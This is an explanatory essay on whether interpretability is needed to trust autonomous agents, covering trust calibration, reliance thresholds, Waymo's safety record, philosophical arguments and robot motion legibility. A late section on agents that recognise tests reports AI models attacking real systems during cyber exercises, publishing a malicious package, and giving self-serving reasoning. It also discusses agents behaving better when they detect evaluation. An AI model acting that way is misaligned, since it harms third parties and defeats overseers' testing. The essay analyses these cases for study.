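# Interpretability as a Requirement for Trusting Autonomous Agents

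## What trusting an autonomous agent involves

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Examples include a robot that finds its way across a hospital and a program built on a language model that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the booking and issues the refund. People hand work to such agents because they do not want to supervise every step, so they depend on what the agent will do. Some rely on a track record from months of watching the agent. Others want to understand why it acts as it does, well enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried, and interpretability is meant to supply that understanding. Whether a track record is enough, or understanding is needed too, depends on what trust is and on the consequences of misplacing it.

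### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for trust in autonomous agents comes from engineers who studied autopilots and factory controllers long before language models existed. AI researchers still use the definition of trust from two of these engineers, John Lee and Katrina See. *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. By this definition, trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something at stake.

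Reliance is the act of depending on the agent, such as switching on the autopilot or letting the refund go out. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because other factors also affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to set it up. Self-confidence also matters. In Lee's experiments with Neville Moray, operators tended towards manual control when they trusted themselves more than the system, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, reports that stated trust and reliance can differ in either direction. Some people say they trust an AI system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet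 shifted their own judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either.

Some philosophers object that we can't trust a machine, only rely on it as we rely on a chair. They argue that trust between people involves good will or a response to commitments, and a machine has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust anyway; participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people think about AI but doesn't refute the philosophers' argument. The distinction between trust and reliance matters little here, since someone who merely relies on a machine has just as much need to foresee what it will do.

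People can misuse automation by relying on it beyond what it can do, or disuse it by rejecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See describe a case of misuse on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Calibrated trust, which matches what the agent can reliably do, guards against both errors.

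A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in particular conditions, as when a driver trusts a lane-keeping system too much in fog and too little in sunshine. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable automation from less capable automation, and specificity, which is whether that trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

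*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow a system's predictions. A published result about "calibrated trust" may therefore describe only users' behaviour.

### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sort the evidence a person might have about automation into three categories. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended.

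People use evidence of how a system performs to infer how it works, and the reverse. An operator who has watched a controller for a year starts to guess at its mechanism, and an engineer who knows the mechanism can estimate how the controller will perform in weather it has never operated in. The engineer's inference is the one that matters in unfamiliar circumstances, because there is no past performance to examine.

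The experiments that Lee and See review also suggest that trust depends on more than the size of an error. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large constant one did, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These reactions are sensible, because people can work around a machine that always reads ten degrees high.

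*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) tries to distinguish trust that a person has good grounds for from trust that happens to turn out well. It starts from two conditions. First, the user must be vulnerable, meaning that they see a bad outcome as both unwelcome and possible. For example, a loan officer who uses an AI credit score knows that the applicant may default. Second, the user's aim in trusting must be to anticipate whether the system will keep a contract, which is any stated behaviour it is supposed to keep up, such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and someone may sensibly trust it with one contract but not another.

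On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is good, because it wouldn't change if the model got worse. Researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing how well the model works, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same sense, and Jacovi and colleagues consider it useful because it lets people get some benefit from an imperfect system.

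They then divide the causes of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning, as when a doctor earns a patient's trust by citing respectable studies. It is extrinsic when it comes from the system's behaviour, as when the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses.

Intrinsic and extrinsic trust are both hard to obtain. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the system's actual reasoning, not just a plausible account of it, and to already have some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist problem and still have no idea whether to believe it. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. The test cases have to resemble the cases the system will meet later, conditions must not change much in between, and the score has to measure whether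 the system fulfills the contract the user cares about. An agent sent into unfamiliar circumstances will, almost by definition, meet cases unlike the test cases, although some argue that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can still be thorough enough.

### When to rely

How sure does one have to be? James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, sets out a rule that goes back to the sociologist James Coleman. Let B be the gain if the agent acts well, L the loss if it does not, and p the probability that it acts well, with B and L both measured against doing without the agent. Relying then brings pB − (1 − p)L on average, and declining brings nothing. Relying is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

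p > L / (B + L).

If gain and loss are equal, the agent only has to be right more than half the time. Suppose instead that a filing agent saves a dollar's worth of work each time it files a document properly and does 99 dollars' worth of damage each time it deletes one (B = 1, L = 99). It breaks even when it is right 99% of the time and is worth using only above that.

James has three complaints about the rule. First, it leaves out alternatives to trusting, such as monitoring or insurance. Monitoring can reduce L, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that for high-consequence tasks, the overhead of monitoring and assurance can make a human the cheaper choice. Second, the rule assumes that people trust only an agent they expect to be trustworthy enough, while James wants to allow for someone who trusts an unreliable agent or refuses to trust a reliable one. This objection weakens the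 rule as a description of people more than as advice. Third, the rule takes p as given, without explaining how anyone comes to know it.

The rule should use p for the case at hand, which can be far from the agent's average. Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right half the time, no better than guessing, until an explanation reveals that it is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. In an invented example, the classifier is right for 95% of one half of loan applicants and 5% of the other half, with B = 1 and L = 4, so the threshold is 80%. A loan officer who knows only the 50% average should never use it. One who can tell the two halves apart should use the same classifier for the first half, gaining an average of 0.75 per applicant in that half.

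The reverse can also happen, and it is more dangerous. Suppose an agent has a 99.5% record, comfortably above the 99% threshold, but all its failures fall in the strangest 1% of its cases. It then acts well in only half of those cases. With B = 1 and L = 99, relying on it there loses 49 per case on average, and its overall record doesn't show this.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how well agents can tell people whether they have succeeded at a task. They ran 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. At the end of each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the agents' confidence for calibration, which is good when 80% confidence goes with 80% success, and for discrimination,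 which is good when successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people find the failures.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Because these ratings were given after the work was finished, they can help someone decide whether to accept a result, but not whether to let the agent act.

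### The vocabulary of interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand why an agent acts as it does, well enough to predict its actions. AI researchers often use the word only for the study of a model's internal workings, but it also covers understanding gained from an agent's behaviour or written reasoning. Interpretability is easy to confuse with explanation and transparency. An explanation is an account of why the agent did or will do something, and it may be false. Transparency is how much of the system is open to inspection. If a company publishes every number inside a neural network, the network is transparent, but people may still be unable to predict what it will do next.

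Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict the agent's output or action on a given input. It is the easiest of these terms to test, because a tester can show people an input, ask what the agent will do, and compare their answers with what it does. Jacovi and colleagues recommend it as a partial check and warn against depending on it alone. Predicting single outputs does not reveal whether a system protects private data, or whether its decisions are fair across a whole population. People may also base their predictions on a cue, such as the look of the interface, that will be missing next time.

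### Acting alone and sharing control

How well a person needs to be able to predict an agent depends on whether the person or the agent makes the final decision. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when acting alone. The reliance rule explains why, since a reviewer who catches most mistakes before they take effect might lower L from 99 to 1, which would lower the threshold from 99% to 50%.

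Most research on trust in AI has dealt with systems that recommend or inform, according to *Assistant or Actor* (2026). When an agent sends an email itself, its user also has to judge whether it should have sent one at all. It is harder to learn how such an agent behaves. Lee and See observe that people can watch a system that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but can see how an automatic pump controller behaves only by letting it run the pump. People therefore often have to risk letting an agent act before they have seen how it performs.

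In shared control, a person and a machine both determine the actions in a task, either at once or by turns. One early system let a mobile robot ask its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and, if no answer came in time, decide for itself. Shared control needs a rule, called arbitration, for how much each side contributes to the final action. In practice, sharing control and leaving the agent alone are not clearly separate. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that experienced users of its coding agent more often let it proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often.

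In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set three requirements for machines that work alongside people. Observability means that each party shows the other the relevant parts of its own state and of what it knows about the task. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. The paper uses this word both for actions that match what a partner expects and for actions that reveal what the agent is trying to do, which other roboticists treat as separate properties. Directability means that each party can steer the other, whether by an order or just a warning. All three apply in both directions, so the machine must also be able to read and anticipate the person. The designer has to provide enough of each for the task, but more is not always better, since a partner who reports everything is hard to follow.

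Johnson and colleagues show what happens without them using a field study of scientists working through a remote robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They were also puzzled by some of its decisions. The robot alone could perform some actions, so the team had no way to overrule it.

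## When a good record is enough for trust and when it is not

The reliance rule requires a value for p, the probability that the agent will act well, and the obvious way to estimate it is from the agent's track record. If an agent has filed 1,000 documents and deleted none, its user has some reason to expect it to file the next one properly. That reason is stronger the longer the record is and the more closely the next task resembles the earlier ones.

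### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has done n tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate, f, may still be above zero, since an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks will usually get through a hundred without trouble. If every task is an independent trial with the same failure rate, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this probability at 5%:

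(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, an observer who sees no failures in n trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent is under the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the observer had reason to think beforehand.

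The rule shows how long a record has to be for a given decision. An agent is worth relying on when its failure rate is below B/(B + L), so a clean record has to contain about 3(B + L)/B trials. For the filing agent, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, that is 300 documents. If the agent deletes one of them, the user needs 473 documents in all, by the exact version of the formula. A patient user could run either number of trials. But the number required grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of loss to gain, and if the loss were a million times the gain, the user would need three million clean trials.

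*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. The report treats each mile as a trial and calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to go without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

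Even that is a minimum, because it assumes that no one dies. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, so they are much easier to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that their death rate was low enough. They also noted that the safer the cars get, the longer it takes to measure how safe they are.

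All these figures assume "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini put it while defending the RAND argument in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If someone updates the software or sends the cars to another city, the old miles count for less, and the formula doesn't measure how much less.

### What driverless fleets have shown

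When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which by June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is nearly the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo was already carrying paying passengers while it covered those miles.

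Waymo's cars did crash over these miles, but far less often than human drivers would have. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for average human drivers on comparable roads. That is about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58 or so for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles. These figures are strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because the main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

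A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has provided one for Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. By city, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, restricts its results to the driverless vehicles it studied.

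Waymo (2026) reports that its safety record carried over when it began serving airports and when it moved into Atlanta, a city with its own road layouts and traffic patterns. Over the first 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The Atlanta record is still too short to establish whether the cars also have fewer serious crashes. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles in the city without a serious crash, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of driving that far without one.

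Waymo's record also has limits. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, and the federal road safety regulator said that every recalled vehicle had the fault. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 in November after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A bigger fleet collects miles faster,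 but its faults do not average out as they would across thousands of different drivers, because every car runs the same software.

The clearest failure in unusual conditions came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally sent a request for confirmation before going on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

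Waymo had good evidence for this procedure, which had worked during smaller outages. But Waymo could not learn from those outages what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help at once. The assumption of independent trials failed then, because each request lengthened the wait for every other car. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that such a jam may be hard to clear for a company that handles each vehicle as a separate case. A crash record also leaves out cars that sit at a junction for half an hour, so a fleet with an excellent crash record can still get in the way of fire engines.

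Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after robotaxis responded badly to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that they will cope with an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also took down mobile networks, so the cars were liable to lose contact with their human helpers when they needed them most. Nobody can collect a long record of robotaxis in major earthquakes, so the proof would have to come from something else.

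### When the mix of cases changes

An agent's record can mislead even if the agent never changes. Consider one that errs in 0.1% of familiar cases and in 20% of unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, its overall error rate is

0.001(1 − u) + 0.2u.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Overall error rate | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 4.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
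| 20% | 4.1% | 95.9% |

With a threshold of 99%, the agent passes comfortably when unfamiliar cases are rare and fails badly when they make up a fifth of its work. It would fall below the threshold once their share passed about 4.5%, which could happen if a company opened in a new country or the weather changed.

An overall pass, like the 99.5% record in the earlier example, doesn't show how well the agent handles unfamiliar cases. This agent acts well in only 80% of them, however common they are, so its user would do better to use it only for familiar work and handle the unfamiliar cases themselves.

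A standard test would probably miss this. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases with the mix in the first row and sees the expected three errors. By the exact formula, the failure rate is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, so the agent passes. Typically, two of the three errors will come from the ten unfamiliar cases. A tester who had sorted the cases by familiarity beforehand would see two errors in ten and start to worry, although with so few cases the true error rate on unfamiliar cases could be anything from about 3% to 56%.

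Sorting is the obvious remedy, but it requires the tester to know what is unfamiliar to the agent, which may not be what looks strange to a person. Waymo's fleet routinely encountered single dark traffic lights but not a whole district of them, while a human driver would see little difference between one dark light and another.

### Trusting an agent that can surprise

Better sampling of an agent's record would not satisfy the philosopher David Danks, whose *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017) distinguishes two grounds for trust. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, even where he doesn't know why. He trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality, although she sometimes surprises him.

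Danks argues that an autonomous agent cannot earn much of the kind of trust people place in computers. It is autonomous, and not merely automatic, because it makes its own decisions and plans. It can therefore act in ways people don't expect, which is often why they want it. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, won their second game partly through a move that no human player would have made. If people confine an agent to behaviour they can foresee, they lose some of what they built it for. Danks therefore thinks people need to know why an agent acts as it does, just as they need to with each other.

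Danks and Heather Roff apply the argument to weapons in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* and in a 2018 paper, *Trust but Verify*. They consider weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator, adjust to changes in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. They argue that war changes too fast and in too many ways for such a weapon to be strongly predictable, so to trust it, soldiers would have to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions. The way armed forces currently buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no opportunity to do so.

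A good record may be enough to trust an agent whose results are dependable, even if its methods are unpredictable. Nobody watching AlphaGo could foresee its next move, but anyone who had seen its results could foresee that it would probably win, and that was the prediction they needed. A surgeon's patient is in the same position. A good record is not enough when the methods themselves can do damage. A Go program can only place stones on a board, but a weapon, or a program with access to a company's files, can reach its goal in a way that nobody would have permitted. Counting only successful missions or completed tasks would not reveal the problem.

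Danks also doubts that people can get the understanding he asks for by watching a machine. We work out each other's reasons easily because we all think in roughly the same way, but machines think differently. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down in case a child is running after it, and a passenger in a self-driving car will expect the car to do the same. The car may register only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Before then, the passenger could have watched it steer carefully past a thousand objects and concluded that it was a considerate driver. Danks suggests that developers could build cars whose reasons people can understand, but that this would be a massive change from how they were building them.

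His doubt is also a problem for Roff and Danks. Soldiers who came to trust a weapon by training beside it might be confident in a mistaken picture of its values. The argument for basing trust on understanding holds only if the understanding is correct, and familiarity does not guarantee that.

### The case for judging by behaviour alone

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first and then gradually stop. Shen thinks AI is no different in principle. An AI system is a computer program that produces the same output whenever it gets the same input, counting any random numbers as part of the input. Since it has no good will to assess, the only question is how it will behave.

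To make that question exact, Shen builds on the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues. A contract has three parts: the range of cases the system will face (D), the measurements that matter (T), such as accuracy or fairness, and a rule (S) that returns 1 if the measured behaviour is good enough and 0 if not. How far someone should trust the system f with the contract is then

P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B ),

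the probability that it will succeed given the evidence about its behaviour, B. The probability is subjective, so two people with different evidence can reasonably disagree.

Shen calls a piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. Some certificates come from running the system. For example, a tester might rotate a picture, see the system misclassify it and conclude that the system will have trouble with other rotated pictures. Others come from the system's design or training, such as a mathematical proof that the order of a network's inputs makes no difference. Shen would grade certificates on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it bears on the contract and whether people can understand it. Certificates for medical models have often failed on the first criterion, because developers tested a model on only one hospital's patients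 and concluded that it would work at another.

If testers can draw plenty of cases from the contract itself, they can measure success directly, which Shen calls estimation. Otherwise, they have to reason from other cases to the ones that matter, which is inference. Shen prefers estimation wherever possible.

The argument about interpretability rests on a ladder of access to the system:

| Level | What a person can do | Questions the person can answer |
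|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, being unaware that the system exists | None |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs | What goes in and what comes out |
| 2 | Run the system at will without seeing inside it | How well it does on any task and any data |
| 3 | Run it at will and see how it works | What it has learned and how it decides |

Someone at level 2 can run the system on any task and any data, and so can gather all the behavioural evidence the formula requires. Level 2 is therefore sufficient for judging trustworthiness, and since it doesn't include examining the system's internals, interpretability is not necessary.

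Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient either, because many real problems also require running the system. Shen imagines a person who can study a system's workings but never run it. Shen allows that this could be enough for a simple program and a simple contract, but as programs grow, engineers stop trusting their reading of the code and run tests. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users of a program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". The behaviour of some programs can only be discovered by running them. Similarly, a drug must go through a trial even when there is a good theory of why it should work.

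A second argument comes from medicine, where some treatments work for reasons nobody knows. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI overrate the explanations doctors have. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium, although nobody can say why it works. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes London's claim that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". According to *Diffused responsibility*, he wants developers to show by experiment that a system is accurate and reliable before anyone worries about explaining it, and he warns that explanations can mislead.

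Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that doctors owe patients an explanation as part of caring for them, even when the system is reliable. He would let doctors use unexplained AI only for patients in dire straits, or when the doctors can confirm its answer independently. London could accept this view of what patients are owed and still hold that a black box can be dependable.

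The comparison with drugs is limited because an autonomous agent may not meet the conditions that make a drug's trial results predictive. Researchers test a drug on people like those who will take it, the molecule stays the same afterwards, and it has the same effect in a trial as outside one. Under these conditions, researchers can predict the drug's effects with much less need to explain how it works.

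### Contracts that nobody can sample

Shen's proof that level 2 is sufficient follows almost directly from the definitions and relies heavily on the phrase "at will". Testers can run a language model as often as their budget allows, but they cannot cause an earthquake at will. For an agent that acts in the world, the input includes the state of the city, the other agents in it and everything that has happened so far. Testers can neither list all these situations nor replay them exactly. Shen accepts that a system is no longer deterministic from the user's point of view once the user cannot control its inputs.

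When testers have no cases from the contract to sample, the formula still returns a probability, but it depends mostly on their judgement about which tested cases resemble the untested ones. Suppose they want to know how robotaxis will behave after an earthquake. They could use the blackout, simulated earthquakes, or millions of ordinary miles as evidence. Each would lead to a different answer, and they can't tell from the record alone which to prefer.

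Other contracts are hard to check by sampling because nobody can state them precisely. "Act ethically", for example, is hard to turn into a measurement. Some researchers see this as a reason to look inside the system, but Shen would rather work on stating the requirement precisely. That is good advice for a loan model, but it is harder to follow for an agent with broad powers, because the list of things the agent must never do has no obvious end.

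Shen concedes more on both points than the paper's title suggests. Interpretability can produce evidence with little or no data. A person who understands how a system works can think of a realistic case that would make it fail, whereas automated searches for failures often produce cases too artificial to matter. Interpretability also helps when people don't yet know exactly what they want. Someone may see how a model reaches its decisions, feel that the model is unfair, and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates.

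Shen thinks interpretability is especially good at revealing failures. In one example, researchers found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because pictures of the sauce in its training data often included a spoon. From this, we can confidently predict that the classifier will miss sauce without a spoon and see sauce wherever there is a spoon, without testing it on many new photographs. Interpretability gives much weaker evidence that a model will work as intended. A list of sensible things a model has learned does not show that it will fulfil its contract, because the list may be missing the one that matters.

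Shen weighs two drawbacks against these benefits. An explanation simplifies the system, so people who use one must also decide whether to trust it. And a system that is easy to understand may do the job worse than an opaque one, in which case the opaque system is more trustworthy.

These concessions narrow the dispute. Shen counts what people learn from looking inside a system as one more kind of behavioural evidence, which feeds into B alongside test results. Testers can usually do without this evidence when they can sample the contract. Otherwise they have to infer how the system will behave, and Shen's account of data efficiency explains why understanding the system helps most in those cases. This supports Danks's conclusion about unfamiliar circumstances without relying on his claim that autonomy always requires understanding.

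### Agents that recognise a test

A record is also weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently under test. An agent might fail in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of its tests, it has about one chance in five million of passing 300 in a row. If it recognises 90% of them, it fails only 0.5% of tests, and its chance of passing all 300 rises to 22%. After such a clean record, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1%. If it recognises every test, it always passes, as a perfectly safe agent would, so an observer can't tell the two apart from a clean record of any length.

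Shen's framework can account for this. The details that reveal the test are part of the input, so the tester hasn't run the system on the inputs that matter. To fix that, the tester has to know which details the agent is responding to. Evidence from the model's written reasoning and internals may help identify them, which gives a tester at level 3 an advantage over one at level 2.

An incident at the AI company Anthropic involved the opposite mistake, in which real systems were taken for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model received a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret piece of text to retrieve. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious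 case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of anything this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. After the incidents, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work and found no other case as bad, which puts the failure rate close to zero. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The pattern is the same as in the changed-circumstances example, but the numbers are far more extreme because models had faced that situation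 in hardly any of the 481 million transcripts.

Two newer models did the same in roughly 30% of runs. They took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the rebuilt version. They might behave better on a real system, or make the same mistake as Mythos 5. Anthropic also warns that models may come to recognise evaluations and behave better in them.

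The incidents also count against relying on explanations. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September it no longer accepted this explanation. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the setting looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

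Much of this better account came from rerunning the model on altered inputs, which needs only level 2 access. Analyses of the model's internals gave weak evidence for the same account. To that extent, the episode supports Shen. But the researchers learned which inputs to alter from the incident itself, and they did not have that information before release.

Anthropic's training data might have given an auditor a reason, before release, to try the missing test, in which a model that has been told its surroundings are fake finds signs that they are real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly tasks on imitation websites and applications, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. The model was right that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic suggests that models trained largely on simulations may lean towards assuming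 they are in one whenever they are unsure.

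## Actions that show what an agent is trying to do

A person working beside a robot may have no record of how it has behaved in similar situations, but they can watch what it is doing. If its arm swings towards a green cup and away from a red one, they will expect it to pick up the green one, even if they have never seen the robot or the cups before. Roboticists have expressed this inference as a formula, which they use to plan movements that reveal a robot's goal early.

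### Inferring a goal from a movement

The inference assumes that agents act efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. A pedestrian who walks straight past the bakery probably isn't going there, since that would mean doubling back. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its goal, and that the principle also holds when people watch robots.

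Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave the principle a mathematical form. Let C be the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The robot has moved from its start, S, to a point Q, and the observer wonders whether it is heading for a goal G. If it is, the whole journey will cost at least as much as the path so far plus the cheapest route from Q to G. Subtracting the cost of the cheapest journey from S to G leaves the extra cost that the movement implies for that goal:

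E(G) = C(path from S to Q) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G),

where V is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. A goal's probability falls exponentially with its extra cost:

P(G | path so far) = P(G) e^(−E(G)) / Z.

P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to the goal beforehand. Z is the sum of P(G) e^(−E(G)) over all possible goals, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The model assumes that observers expect the lowest-cost path but wouldn't be astonished by a slightly longer one, so it makes paths exponentially less probable as their cost rises. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of the observed movement given a goal into the probability of that goal given the movement. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of every path the robot could take to each goal, but the formula approximates this by using only the lowest-cost path.

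Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), with one possible goal at (−1, 4) and another at (1, 4). The observer initially considers them equally likely, and the cost is path length. The robot heads straight for the right-hand goal. A quarter of the way there, at (0.25, 1), it has travelled 1.03 units and has 3.09 to go, which is the shortest possible journey, so the extra cost is zero. If it were going to the left-hand goal, it would still have 3.25 to go, and its journey would be 0.16 longer than necessary. The probability of the right-hand goal is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−0.16)), or about 0.54, so the observer's best guess is only slightly better than chance.

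Now suppose the robot goes to (1, 1) first and then straight up to the same goal. This route is 7% longer than the straight one. Going through (1, 1) adds 0.29 to the shortest route to the right-hand goal and 0.90 to the shortest route to the left-hand one, so at that point the right-hand goal has a probability of about 0.65. The robot has also travelled further by then, but that explains little of the difference, because the probability would be only 0.56 after the same distance on the straight path.

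These numbers depend on how much weight the observer gives to a detour. If every unit of length counted double, the 0.65 would become 0.77. Geometry alone doesn't determine that weight, so someone has to estimate it from real people.

### Predictable and legible motion

The straight path suits an observer who already knows the goal, because predictable motion matches what that observer expects. In the model, the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost C, and a path's predictability score is e^(−C). The detour suits an observer who doesn't know the goal, because legible motion lets them infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the two kinds of motion to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which a friend would expect to find there.

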